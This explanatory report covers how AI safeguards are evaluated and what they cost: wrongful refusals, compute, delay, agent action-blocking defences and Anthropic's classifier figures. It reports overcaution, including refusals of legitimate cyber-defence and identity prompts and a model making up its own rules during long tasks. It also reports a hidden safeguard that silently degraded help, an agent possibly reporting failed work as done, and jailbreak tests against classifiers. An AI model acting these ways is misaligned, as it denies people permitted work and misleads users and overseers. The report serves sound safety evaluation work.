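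Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published by early 2025. OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave results from before and after mitigation. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they still refused, and Google had tested only the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. A baseline like Meta's underestimates what the model can do and makes the safeguards look less effective, because it already includes part of their effect.

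The paper also contains a small case study of four models. The researchers measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that almost never triggered refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a classifier rated unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
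|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 know about the same amount, but GPT-4o complied several times as often, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed the difference. If the limit for acceptable risk is 60% accuracy, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but if it is 80%, all four models could be released. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version for general readers, calls these thresholds arbitrary.

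The case study illustrates the decision better than it measures the effect of safeguards. With 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 16 points. The researchers had no access to versions without mitigation, so they used the released models for both tests and can't say how much of o1's low compliance came from its safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals is useful even when a company has shown that the model lacks dangerous abilities, because the results help it prepare for more capable models. Some people think one good argument for safety is enough. In response to critics who point out that better prompting might reveal more than ability tests found, Bowen and colleagues recommend treating the results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. Making a version of the model that never refuses also creates something worth stealing, so they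 recommend strict access controls, which reduce that risk but do not remove it. They accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, and suggest that companies share them with government institutes and publish at least whether a model crossed a set threshold.

A harder problem is that a version of the model from before the mitigation may not exist. If developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, they have to build a "helpful-only" version specially for the test. Any difference between the two versions may then include side effects of the extra training. Bowen and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 models refused much less after helpful-only training but kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions. This offers some reassurance that the extra training does not reduce ability, though the test covers only one kind of ability.

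Their reporting standard covers dangerous abilities, refusals of dangerous requests and resistance to attack, but not refusals of harmless requests. A developer that has the model both with and without the intervention could measure these by running a set of harmless prompts through each version, which would take little extra work.

### Computing power, delay and lost ability

Evaluators should also measure other costs against a baseline, using the same hardware and requests. For example, Anthropic reported the extra computing power that its early classifiers required.

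Zhang and colleagues recorded the price per request with and without two defences. ECSO can call the model up to four times per request, and for the typical model it used about 1.4 times as many tokens as no defence. SAGE made requests cheaper on four of five models. On Gemini 2.0 Flash the price fell from $0.00063 to $0.00032, probably in part because SAGE often made the model give a short refusal instead of an answer, a loss that the price alone does not show.

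Delay is easy to attribute to the wrong cause. A batch of 100 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took 512 seconds without a defence and 3,326 seconds with the ECSO defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the time to Google's queue for batch jobs rather than to the model's computation.

Luo and Han measured delay on one type of graphics processor, with Llama 3 8B as the protected model. They recommend three combinations of defences for different priorities. They again measure usefulness as the win rate on ordinary instructions, and both percentages are relative to the undefended models.

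| Priority | Fall in attack success | Loss of usefulness | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | 9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
| Usefulness | 94.6% | 7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Low memory use | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The defences in the security combination are more than five times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model they protect. They would be a small addition to a much larger model, so a percentage increase in computing power means little unless the evaluator also states the size of the baseline model. A relative fall in attack success likewise means little without the starting rate, because a 90% reduction can be a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. In Luo and Han's pilot tests, attacks on the strongest commercial models almost always failed without any added defence. Extra defences could prevent very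 few attacks on those models, but could still slow down answers and block harmless requests.

Different measures of lost ability can give conflicting results. Luo and Han tested their combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of which rejected any of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts without a defence. With the security combination, GPT-5.4-mini became 1.4% more useful on ordinary instructions but wrongly rejected 7.6% of the XSTest prompts. With the low-memory combination, both models rejected only 1.2% of the prompts, but their usefulness fell by 6.3% and 10.1%. Luo and Han attribute the higher rejection rates to extreme borderline questions, such as requests for a fictional character's credit card details. A developer who measured only wrongful rejections would choose a different combination from one who measured only usefulness.

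### Defences in combination

How much a defence adds also depends on which other defences are already running. Luo and Han tested two guardrails that screen requests, the tiny PromptGuard and the much larger WildGuard, separately and together.

| Guardrails | Fall in attack success | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 54.0% | 0.8% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | 9.6% |
| Both | 86.7% | 9.6% |

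For a developer who already runs WildGuard, adding PromptGuard improves protection by 6.8 points with no measurable loss of usefulness. For a developer who starts with PromptGuard, adding WildGuard improves protection by 32.7 points and reduces usefulness by 8.8 points. Neither developer could work out these figures by adding up the results of separate tests.

When defences change the prompt, the order in which they are applied affects the results. Self-Reminder followed by another prompt-based defence, ICD, cut attack success by 21.9% and usefulness by 9.7%. In the reverse order, the cuts were 30.5% and 13.9%. Luo and Han chose the best defences at each stage before combining stages, because testing every combination would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that this method could miss two defences that look mediocre separately but work well together.

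### Actions denied to AI agents

An agent acts through tools, such as a program that sends money or reads a file, and a defence can refuse individual actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured which actions such defences refuse and allow, using a testing tool of the same name. The tool takes 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, and replays the benchmark's own solution to each. At every step it proposes possible next actions to the defence and records whether the defence allows them. No agent takes part at this stage, so an agent's mistakes can't affect the count.

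Of the proposed actions, 1,432 were necessary or allowed for the task. The researchers also had an agent attempt all the tasks without any attacks, both with and without each defence. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defence's decisions.

| Defence | Entitled actions refused | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 126 of 1,432 (8.8%) | 85.6% | 74.2% | −11.3 |
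| Progent | 325 of 1,432 (22.7%) | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0 |
| AC4A | 442 of 1,432 (30.9%) | 85.6% | 50.5% | −35.1 |
| CaMeL | 594 of 1,432 (41.5%) | 86.6% | 64.9% | −21.6 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 4 to 8 of 316 (1.3–2.5%) | 92.4% | 89.0% | −3.4 |

The number of refused actions is a poor predictor of how many tasks fail as a result. Progent refused more than a fifth of the entitled actions without lowering the share of completed tasks, while Permission Assistant refused far fewer but lowered that share by 11 points. Many entitled actions are optional or can be taken at another time, but refusing one essential action is enough to make a task fail. Progent also refused 16 actions at one point in a task and allowed the same actions at another, although both orders were valid. This inconsistency could confuse a user even if the agent finishes the task.

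Losing more tasks did not make a defence more secure. The researchers also measured the share of unnecessary actions each defence allowed, giving more weight to harmful ones such as irreversible payments. Progent allowed 10.3% and AC4A 11.1%, but AC4A reduced task completion by 35 points while Progent did not reduce it. Auto mode refused almost no entitled actions, but it allowed 30.1% of the unnecessary ones.

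The model that makes the decisions is also part of the defence. When Sharma, Lin and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, AC4A's cost rose from 35.1 to 46.4 points, the largest in the study. Evaluators therefore need to name that model as well as the defence.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Each task is worth about one percentage point, and the same agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 85.6% of the tasks without a defence in some comparisons and 87.6% in another. The 3.4-point drop with auto mode is not much larger than that gap. The defences' decisions also vary because each defence relies on a language model. When the researchers asked the same defence identical questions again, it gave the same decisions only 91% to 98% of the time.

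## Whom do wrongful refusals affect, and what other harms can interventions cause?

A wrongful refusal rate is an average over everyone who uses the system, even after an evaluator has subtracted a proper baseline. A classifier can have a low average rate and still block a quarter of harmless biology requests, as in an earlier example. Studies of particular users and topics show how uneven the burden can be.

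### Students defending a network

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams keep live computer systems running while professional attackers try to break in. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests for help from the competition, each answered once by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They counted every refusal as wrongful because the students had permission to defend the systems.

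The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The table shows how unevenly those refusals fell.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis (reading records of a system's activity) | 0% |
| With an attack-related word | 30.5% |
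| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a claim of permission, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

Requests that contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "bypass", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, an article about the study, calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. But the published rates imply that only about 118 requests contained such a word and that these account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have another cause. A program that predicted refusals from a request's overall meaning had an AUROC of 0.827, while one that used only attack words and claims of permission reached 0.572, barely better than guessing.

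Refusals also clustered among requests with similar meanings. The models refused 32.7% of requests whose closest match was refused, compared with 12.3% of those whose closest match was answered. A student who follows a refused question with a related one is therefore more likely than average to be refused again.

Claims of permission seemed to make refusals more likely. The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests with both an attack word and a claim of permission, but the published percentages imply that there were only 10 such requests, 5 of which were refused. When the researchers had requests rewritten without the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This comparison is better because the task stays the same. However, the paper describes rewriting the refused requests, and if the team re-ran only those, the rate could only have fallen or stayed the same, whatever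 effect the rewriting had.

The breakdown by task is less certain than the overall figure. The team detected refusals by searching for fixed phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which could easily appear in a helpful explanation of malware. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase search flagged 50%, so the paper calls its rates upper bounds.

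The sample doesn't quite support that, because it contained four times the usual share of flagged answers. The published agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals and 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. If the sample is representative of each kind of answer, the true total would be

0.65 × 291 + 0.05 × 2,099 ≈ 294

That is almost the same as 291, but many of the refusals would be in different places. The text also doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

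The models also could not see the setting that made these requests permissible. To train team members, one student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. Llama refused, then answered a reworded version. The request was legitimate, but the same words could come from someone planning a break-in. A model can therefore avoid some of these wrongful refusals only if it can reliably tell who is asking, as in OpenAI's scheme for vetted users. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

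### Demographic groups

Refusals can also fall unevenly according to whom a request mentions. To compare groups, an evaluator must allow for the fact that some groups appear in more harmful test prompts than others. Hasan and Biswas, whose audit of 21 open models appeared earlier, adjust each group's refusal rate to the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the whole test:

adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless) + P(refusal | group, harmful) × P(harmful)

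Δ = observed rate − adjusted rate

Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 30% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If half of the prompts about group A and 60% of those about group B are harmful, the observed rates are 20% and 22%. If half of the whole test is harmful, the adjusted rate is 20% for both. Δ is then zero for A and 2 points for B, and the difference comes entirely from the larger share of harmful prompts about B.

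Hasan and Biswas calculated Δ on ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 machine-generated English prompts about 13 groups, half of them toxic. The largest gap in their full results was 1.16 points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability. They report a gap of 2.16 points for another model, Teuken, in the text, but their table shows none above 0.88 for that model. Either way, the mix of prompts had only a small effect.

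Δ doesn't measure whether a model over-protects a group, although a positive value is interpreted that way. A model could refuse 30% of harmless prompts about one group and 5% about another, and Δ would still be zero for both if the two groups had the same mix as the whole test.

The refusal rate on harmless prompts alone is more useful here. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. With more than 9,000 harmless prompts per group on average, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and a second judge gave almost the same overall rate. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who was proud of being Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. These rates are for prompts about each group, which may come from people outside it, so they can't show how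 often Jewish or Latino users are refused.

The audit also reports the opposite error, in which models protect disabled people less well than other groups. The evidence for this is weaker. Airavata-7B gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.22% of toxic prompts overall. But DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of unsafe answers for any group, 0.05%, on prompts about mental disability, and most other models show no clear gap.

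### Language and place

Most safety testing is in English, and the audit used only English. Results from Aziz and colleagues for languages such as Yoruba and Khmer suggest that over-refusal may be higher in other languages. A guardrail can also fail in a language it supports, because people who share a language may disagree about what is harmful.

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) of Chunghwa Telecom's laboratories tested existing guardrails on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 20% of them harmful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7.0% of the harmless prompts and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.6%. Google's ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard each flagged less than 1%.

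Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode, which also blocks controversial texts, wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless prompts (3.9%), about three times as many as its loose mode. Eighteen of the 21 concerned politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which the Taiwanese annotators considered ordinary civic discussion. Chu and colleagues point out that such a prompt is sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places. Whether the flag is an error therefore depends on where the user lives, which a single false positive rate for Mandarin would hide.

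The team then trained Llama Guard 3 further on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts. The share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 2.6% to 0.2%, while the share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 56.4% to 94.0%. Adapting a guardrail to a place can apparently reduce wrongful blocks without weakening protection for users there.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and Chu and colleagues had no second dataset. They also chose harmless examples that automated filters had scored as low in toxicity, which probably made them easy to recognize as harmless. The 0.2% false alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 532 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be about 1%.

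### Harms other than refusal

An intervention can also do harm when it correctly detects a risk. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a person may feel when a chatbot suddenly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons. If the person really is at risk of self-harm, the flag is a true positive, so even a false positive rate of zero would not rule out this harm.

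Their argument relies on an analogy with psychotherapy. People can come to trust a chatbot as they would a therapist, and therapists regard ending treatment without a transition as abandonment. An abrupt refusal might therefore make somebody feel ashamed or rejected and discourage them from seeking help again. Many people could be exposed. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these people's conversations ended abruptly, or how many of them felt worse afterwards.

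The paper is explicitly conceptual. Its main illustration is one anonymised social media post by a user who felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. Ni and Yang propose a gradual ending in which the system explains its limits in plain words, offers at least two safe options and agrees on a next step. This seems kinder, but it could keep someone talking to a chatbot when they need human help. A developer could test it by randomly varying how the system ends such conversations, then measuring users' distress and whether they contacted a helpline.

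A safety instruction might also make a system behave worse. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title uses the medical term for harm caused by treatment, reports simulations in which ten AI agents play residents of a closed facility. Over 15 turns, an authority figure introduces sexual coercion and punishes those who resist. Some or all of the agents receive an English instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people, while the conversation takes place in one of 16 languages.

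Fukui, a psychiatrist, scored each simulation with an index of "collective pathology", in which a higher score is worse:

index = *z*(private thoughts) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective speech)

Each *z* is how many standard deviations a simulation is from the average, based on counts of text markers and keywords. In 150 simulations with Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. A larger study of 1,174 simulations found improvement in eight languages. The index rose in the other eight, most in Dutch, Italian and French, but the average effect across those eight was not statistically significant.

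This is weak evidence of harm. The difference between the two sets of languages came from the "private thoughts" part of the index, which counts text in brackets or between asterisks. The instruction's effects on sexual content and protective speech did not differ significantly between the two sets. Fukui also sorted the languages by whether the index had risen or fallen, which guaranteed some gap between the sets. No native speakers reviewed the translated materials, and the Japanese result did not recur with GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model.

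A second index, meant to capture a gap between words and actions, rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But the index adds protective speech and subtracts sexual content, so it tends to rise when the instruction works as intended. The study still gives developers a reason to test a safety instruction in every language where they use it, since an English test could not have found any of these differences.

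Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* of a broader harm, that governments and companies can use safety methods for censorship. The same refusal training that teaches a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can teach it to withhold political criticism. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Their cases show that this happens, but not how much safety research has added to it, since the same governments already controlled search engines and online news.

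An evaluation of one product can't measure that wider effect, but it can show whether the product suppresses legitimate speech, as long as someone other than the operator labels the prompts. A company that wants its model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would count those refusals as true positives.

### Are wrongful refusals a small price?

Someone can accept all of this and still favour strict safeguards. A user who gets a wrongful refusal can usually rephrase the question, try another tool or ask a colleague, and loses a few minutes. If the safeguard stops even one person from making a biological weapon, that seems likely to outweigh any number of lost minutes.

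The comparison can be made explicit. An intervention does more good than harm if

*H* > (*FP* ÷ *TP*) × *c*

where *H* is the average harm that it prevents by stopping one harmful request, *c* is the average cost of one wrongful refusal, and *FP* and *TP* are the numbers of false and true positives. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier stopped 90 harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, *H* would have to exceed about 5.6 times *c*. With a rate of 5%, it would have to exceed about 560 times *c*. If a wrongful refusal costs ten minutes, that is 93 hours of other people's time for each harmful request stopped, which is a bargain if the request could have led to mass deaths and a poor trade if it was for an insulting joke.

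The argument therefore works best for a narrow set of dangers. It does little to justify refusing harmless messages about Jewish identity or blocking political discussion in Taiwan. Even for the most serious dangers, the estimate of *H* has to account for the chance that the attacker would have failed anyway or found the answer elsewhere.

The claim that refusals are mild is also weakest for the people who are refused most often. A student whose network is under attack may not have ten minutes to rephrase a request. An AI agent may be unable to rephrase, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could fail silently and report the job as done, though they did not test this. Some of the people refused are also trying to prevent the same kind of harm as the safeguard. If a refusal delays the repair of a hospital's computers, it adds to the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, so the safeguard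 could in principle cause more damage than it prevents.

Delay is the easiest of these consequences to measure. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. A correlation would be hard to interpret anyway, because teams under heavier attack would probably ask more sensitive questions and also score worse. A better test would randomly assign teams the same model with or without safeguards, then compare how quickly they restored their systems. Similar times would support the view that the effects of refusals are mild.

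Evaluators could measure how often people abandon tasks to learn whether they get help despite a wrongful refusal. A company can use its logs to count how many users rephrase after a refusal, how many of those get an answer and how many users stop. The logs don't show whether those who stopped found help elsewhere, so the company would also have to ask some of them. For agents, an evaluator can check the finished work directly, including whether the agent reported that a step had failed.

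A harmless user who switches to an unguarded model after a refusal may lose unrelated protections, while an attacker who switches reduces the harm that the safeguard prevents. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can freely choose unguarded tools, but defenders cannot because of their employers' rules. This is plausible, but they offer no data, and the difference matters less if the unguarded tools are much weaker. Surveys or records of which tools people use could show how often each group switches, whereas one company's logs show only that a user has left.

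Data on appeals can show whether refusals are reversible. A company could publish how many people appeal, how often it changes its decision and how long that takes. Few people will appeal a refusal they can get around by rephrasing in a minute, so a low number of appeals would not prove that refusals are harmless. Public complaints, such as those from biologists and security researchers about Fable 5, probably overstate the harm, because the people who lost most are the most likely to complain. Decision times are less affected by these biases, and they matter because restoring access after three days corrects the mistake but doesn't help someone whose system was under attack on the first day.

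## How did Anthropic report the costs of its classifiers from 2025 to 2026?

When complaints about Fable 5 began in June 2026, Anthropic had been publishing figures on the burden its classifiers placed on harmless users for more than a year. The figures run from a research paper in early 2025 to product announcements in late 2026, an unusually long record for one kind of intervention at one company. Readers can therefore see how the figures changed as the classifiers moved from research into a product.

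### Three systems in the 2025 paper

Sharma and colleagues reported costs for three systems in their paper on Constitutional Classifiers. The first was a prototype designed to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with thresholds set for maximum protection. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and nearly all of those refusals were false positives, since hardly any of that traffic can have been about weapons. An improved version covering the same weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. For the third system, the team narrowed the subject to chemical weapons, expanded the list of permitted topics and built the classifiers from a smaller model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

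The paper's best-known safety result is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype in more than 3,000 estimated hours of trying. But the prototype refused almost half of its traffic, which would make a product unusable. The team tested the later chemical-weapons system with automated attacks, then invited the public to attack a system for the same subject during a week in February 2025. In their announcement of the paper, Sharma and colleagues report that four participants got past all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Combining the prototype's protection with the later system's costs therefore makes the trade-off look better than the evidence supports.

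The team measured the rise in refusals by comparing refusal rates with and without classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. In the announcement, the team described this rise as not statistically significant, but the true rise is unlikely to be zero if both versions handled the same conversations, as the description implies. Adding classifiers can only add refusals, so the 19 extra refusals are real unless the model's own answers changed between runs. The sampling error would then put the true rise between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. A test that treats the two refusal rates as coming from separate samples can easily miss a difference of that size.

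The 0.38 points reflect how many wrongful refusals Sharma and colleagues were willing to accept, as well as how good the classifiers are. The team looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding limits it had set for false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 points to the false positive rate for longer conversations. They could also flag at most 5% of single questions.

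The appendices contain higher rates for chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, almost doubling refusals. The added 3.4% is about nine times the increase on ordinary traffic. On exam questions, the false positive rate was 1.50% for chemistry in MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, and 26.05% for chemistry in GPQA, a graduate-level test. The researchers attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection.

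The 23.7% is an estimate based on prices. The team took 1,000 real requests and answers, counted the tokens that the model and the classifiers would process, and multiplied by Anthropic's price for each model. The average request contained about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. The input classifier rereads the whole request, so it accounts for about 97% of the tokens the classifiers read. The estimate doesn't include any extra time users spent waiting.

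### A rise of 0.38 points and a rate of 0.05%

In January 2026, Anthropic published a second design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system blocks an exchange only if the combined score of the probe and the classifier is high enough.

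The researchers ran this system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, meaning that it judged real traffic but did not act on its judgments. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The stronger classifier therefore flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received.

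Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with what they call a refusal rate of 0.38% in the earlier paper. Sharma and colleagues correctly describe the 0.38 as an increase over the refusals that the model already made, so the total refusal rate with classifiers was higher. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), the announcement of the second paper, also calls the 0.38 an increase. However, it compares the two figures and reports an 87% drop, even though they differ in almost every respect.

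| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Rise of 0.38 points | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Refusals added to the model's own | Everything the classifiers flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 | One month of traffic, number not given |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

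Some of these differences make the improvement look too large. A conversation can contain many queries, so a rate of 0.05% per query could mean that classifiers interrupt up to 1% of 20-query conversations. Other differences make the improvement look too small, because the new system covers more subjects and the model would have refused some of the flagged queries anyway. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether the true drop was larger or smaller than 87%.

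The same paper has a better comparison. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design to cover the wider range of subjects and reported its refusal rate on production queries alongside those of the newer systems. The costs below are relative to the older design.

| System | Computing cost of classifiers | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
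| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though even this comparison isn't exact because the systems protected different models. The final system refused more queries than the two intermediate designs, but it used much less compute and probably protected better. People who attacked it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four, so luck may explain part of the difference.

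The claim that the new system is 40 times cheaper uses the most expensive row as its baseline (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43), which the paper's abstract states. Compared with the older design, the system is about 29 times cheaper. Anthropic also said in its announcement that the system would increase computing costs by roughly 1% if it ran on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The shadow deployment used Sonnet 4.5, which is probably cheaper to run than Opus 4.0, so the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to Sonnet's computing costs.

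Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues measured the share of all queries. The two are almost identical when harmful queries are rare. The shadow deployment probably matters more than this difference. In live use, a person whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it and trigger the classifier again. These extra flags don't occur in a shadow deployment, because it never blocks anybody.

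In the second paper, Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. Their main text doesn't give a figure, whereas the 2025 paper gave one for each of its chemistry tests.

### Fable 5 at launch

In June 2026, Anthropic announced Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. They covered offensive cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The company reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8.

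The launch figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% from January because it measures sessions rather than queries. Anthropic didn't publish how many queries a session contained or how the flags clustered. It also gave only an upper limit, so the true figure could have been 4.9% or 1%.

Block rates were much higher in the affected fields. In a small test published under the name seconds0, Fable 5 received 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered the same 120 questions with no blocks.

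With only 15 questions per subject, the true rate for college chemistry could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Even the low end is far above the 1.50% that Sharma and colleagues measured on MMLU chemistry questions in 2025. The likely reason is that Anthropic decided to block most of chemistry and biology, whereas the earlier classifiers looked only for chemical weapons, so classifier accuracy may have had little to do with the difference.

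The same safeguards affected organisations that test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a set of ten tests, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers, so its score describes a mix of the two models. Vals AI, another tester, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither set measures what Fable 5 itself can do in those subjects. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, wasn't available to the public, so outsiders couldn't use it to measure performance without those safeguards.

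Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interruptions from its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business benefits when customers use several models, so his account is suggestive at best.

The safeguards also reduced business customers' privacy. Anthropic began to keep all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. This affects even customers whose requests the classifiers never flag, and refusal rates don't measure it.

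### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that acted without telling the user. It limited the model's help with frontier language model development, such as building training systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic's original system card listed methods such as altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. The safeguard didn't refuse requests or pass them to a weaker model. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions before.

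The estimate implies a heavy burden on a few customers, though it is small overall. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They were probably heavier users than average, which would make the share smaller.

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) explains the problem as a customer who trains small AI models for his own travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, his problem had no solution or a hidden restriction had triggered. He also argues that the boundary of "frontier" development is unclear because ordinary software companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. His article gives the estimate as 0.03% of developers, although Anthropic's figure was a share of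 traffic.

The field's usual measures also fail to detect a hidden safeguard. Affected responses would count as answers in a test of over-refusal and wouldn't appear in a count of fallbacks. On a benchmark, the model would only seem slightly less able. Any session that the safeguard affected could have counted among the 95% that Anthropic described as free of fallbacks. Only Anthropic could measure the harm, and users couldn't rephrase or appeal because they didn't know the safeguard had affected them.

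The safeguard lasted about two days. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called it "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised on 11 June. Anthropic then revised the system card to describe a visible safeguard that sends such requests to an Opus model.

On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) cited the system card of 9 June and described the hidden safeguard in the present tense, although that description was more than five months out of date. A day later, Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) gave 10 June as the date of withdrawal. It also reported that Edwin Arbus, who works on product and community communication at Anthropic, had admitted that the company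 was wrong not to tell users.

Arbus was answering new complaints that Claude sabotaged long machine-learning projects. He denied that Anthropic had trained it to sabotage projects and blamed "excessive caution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. If he is right, the behavior was a form of over-refusal in long tasks. He gave no figure for how often it happens.

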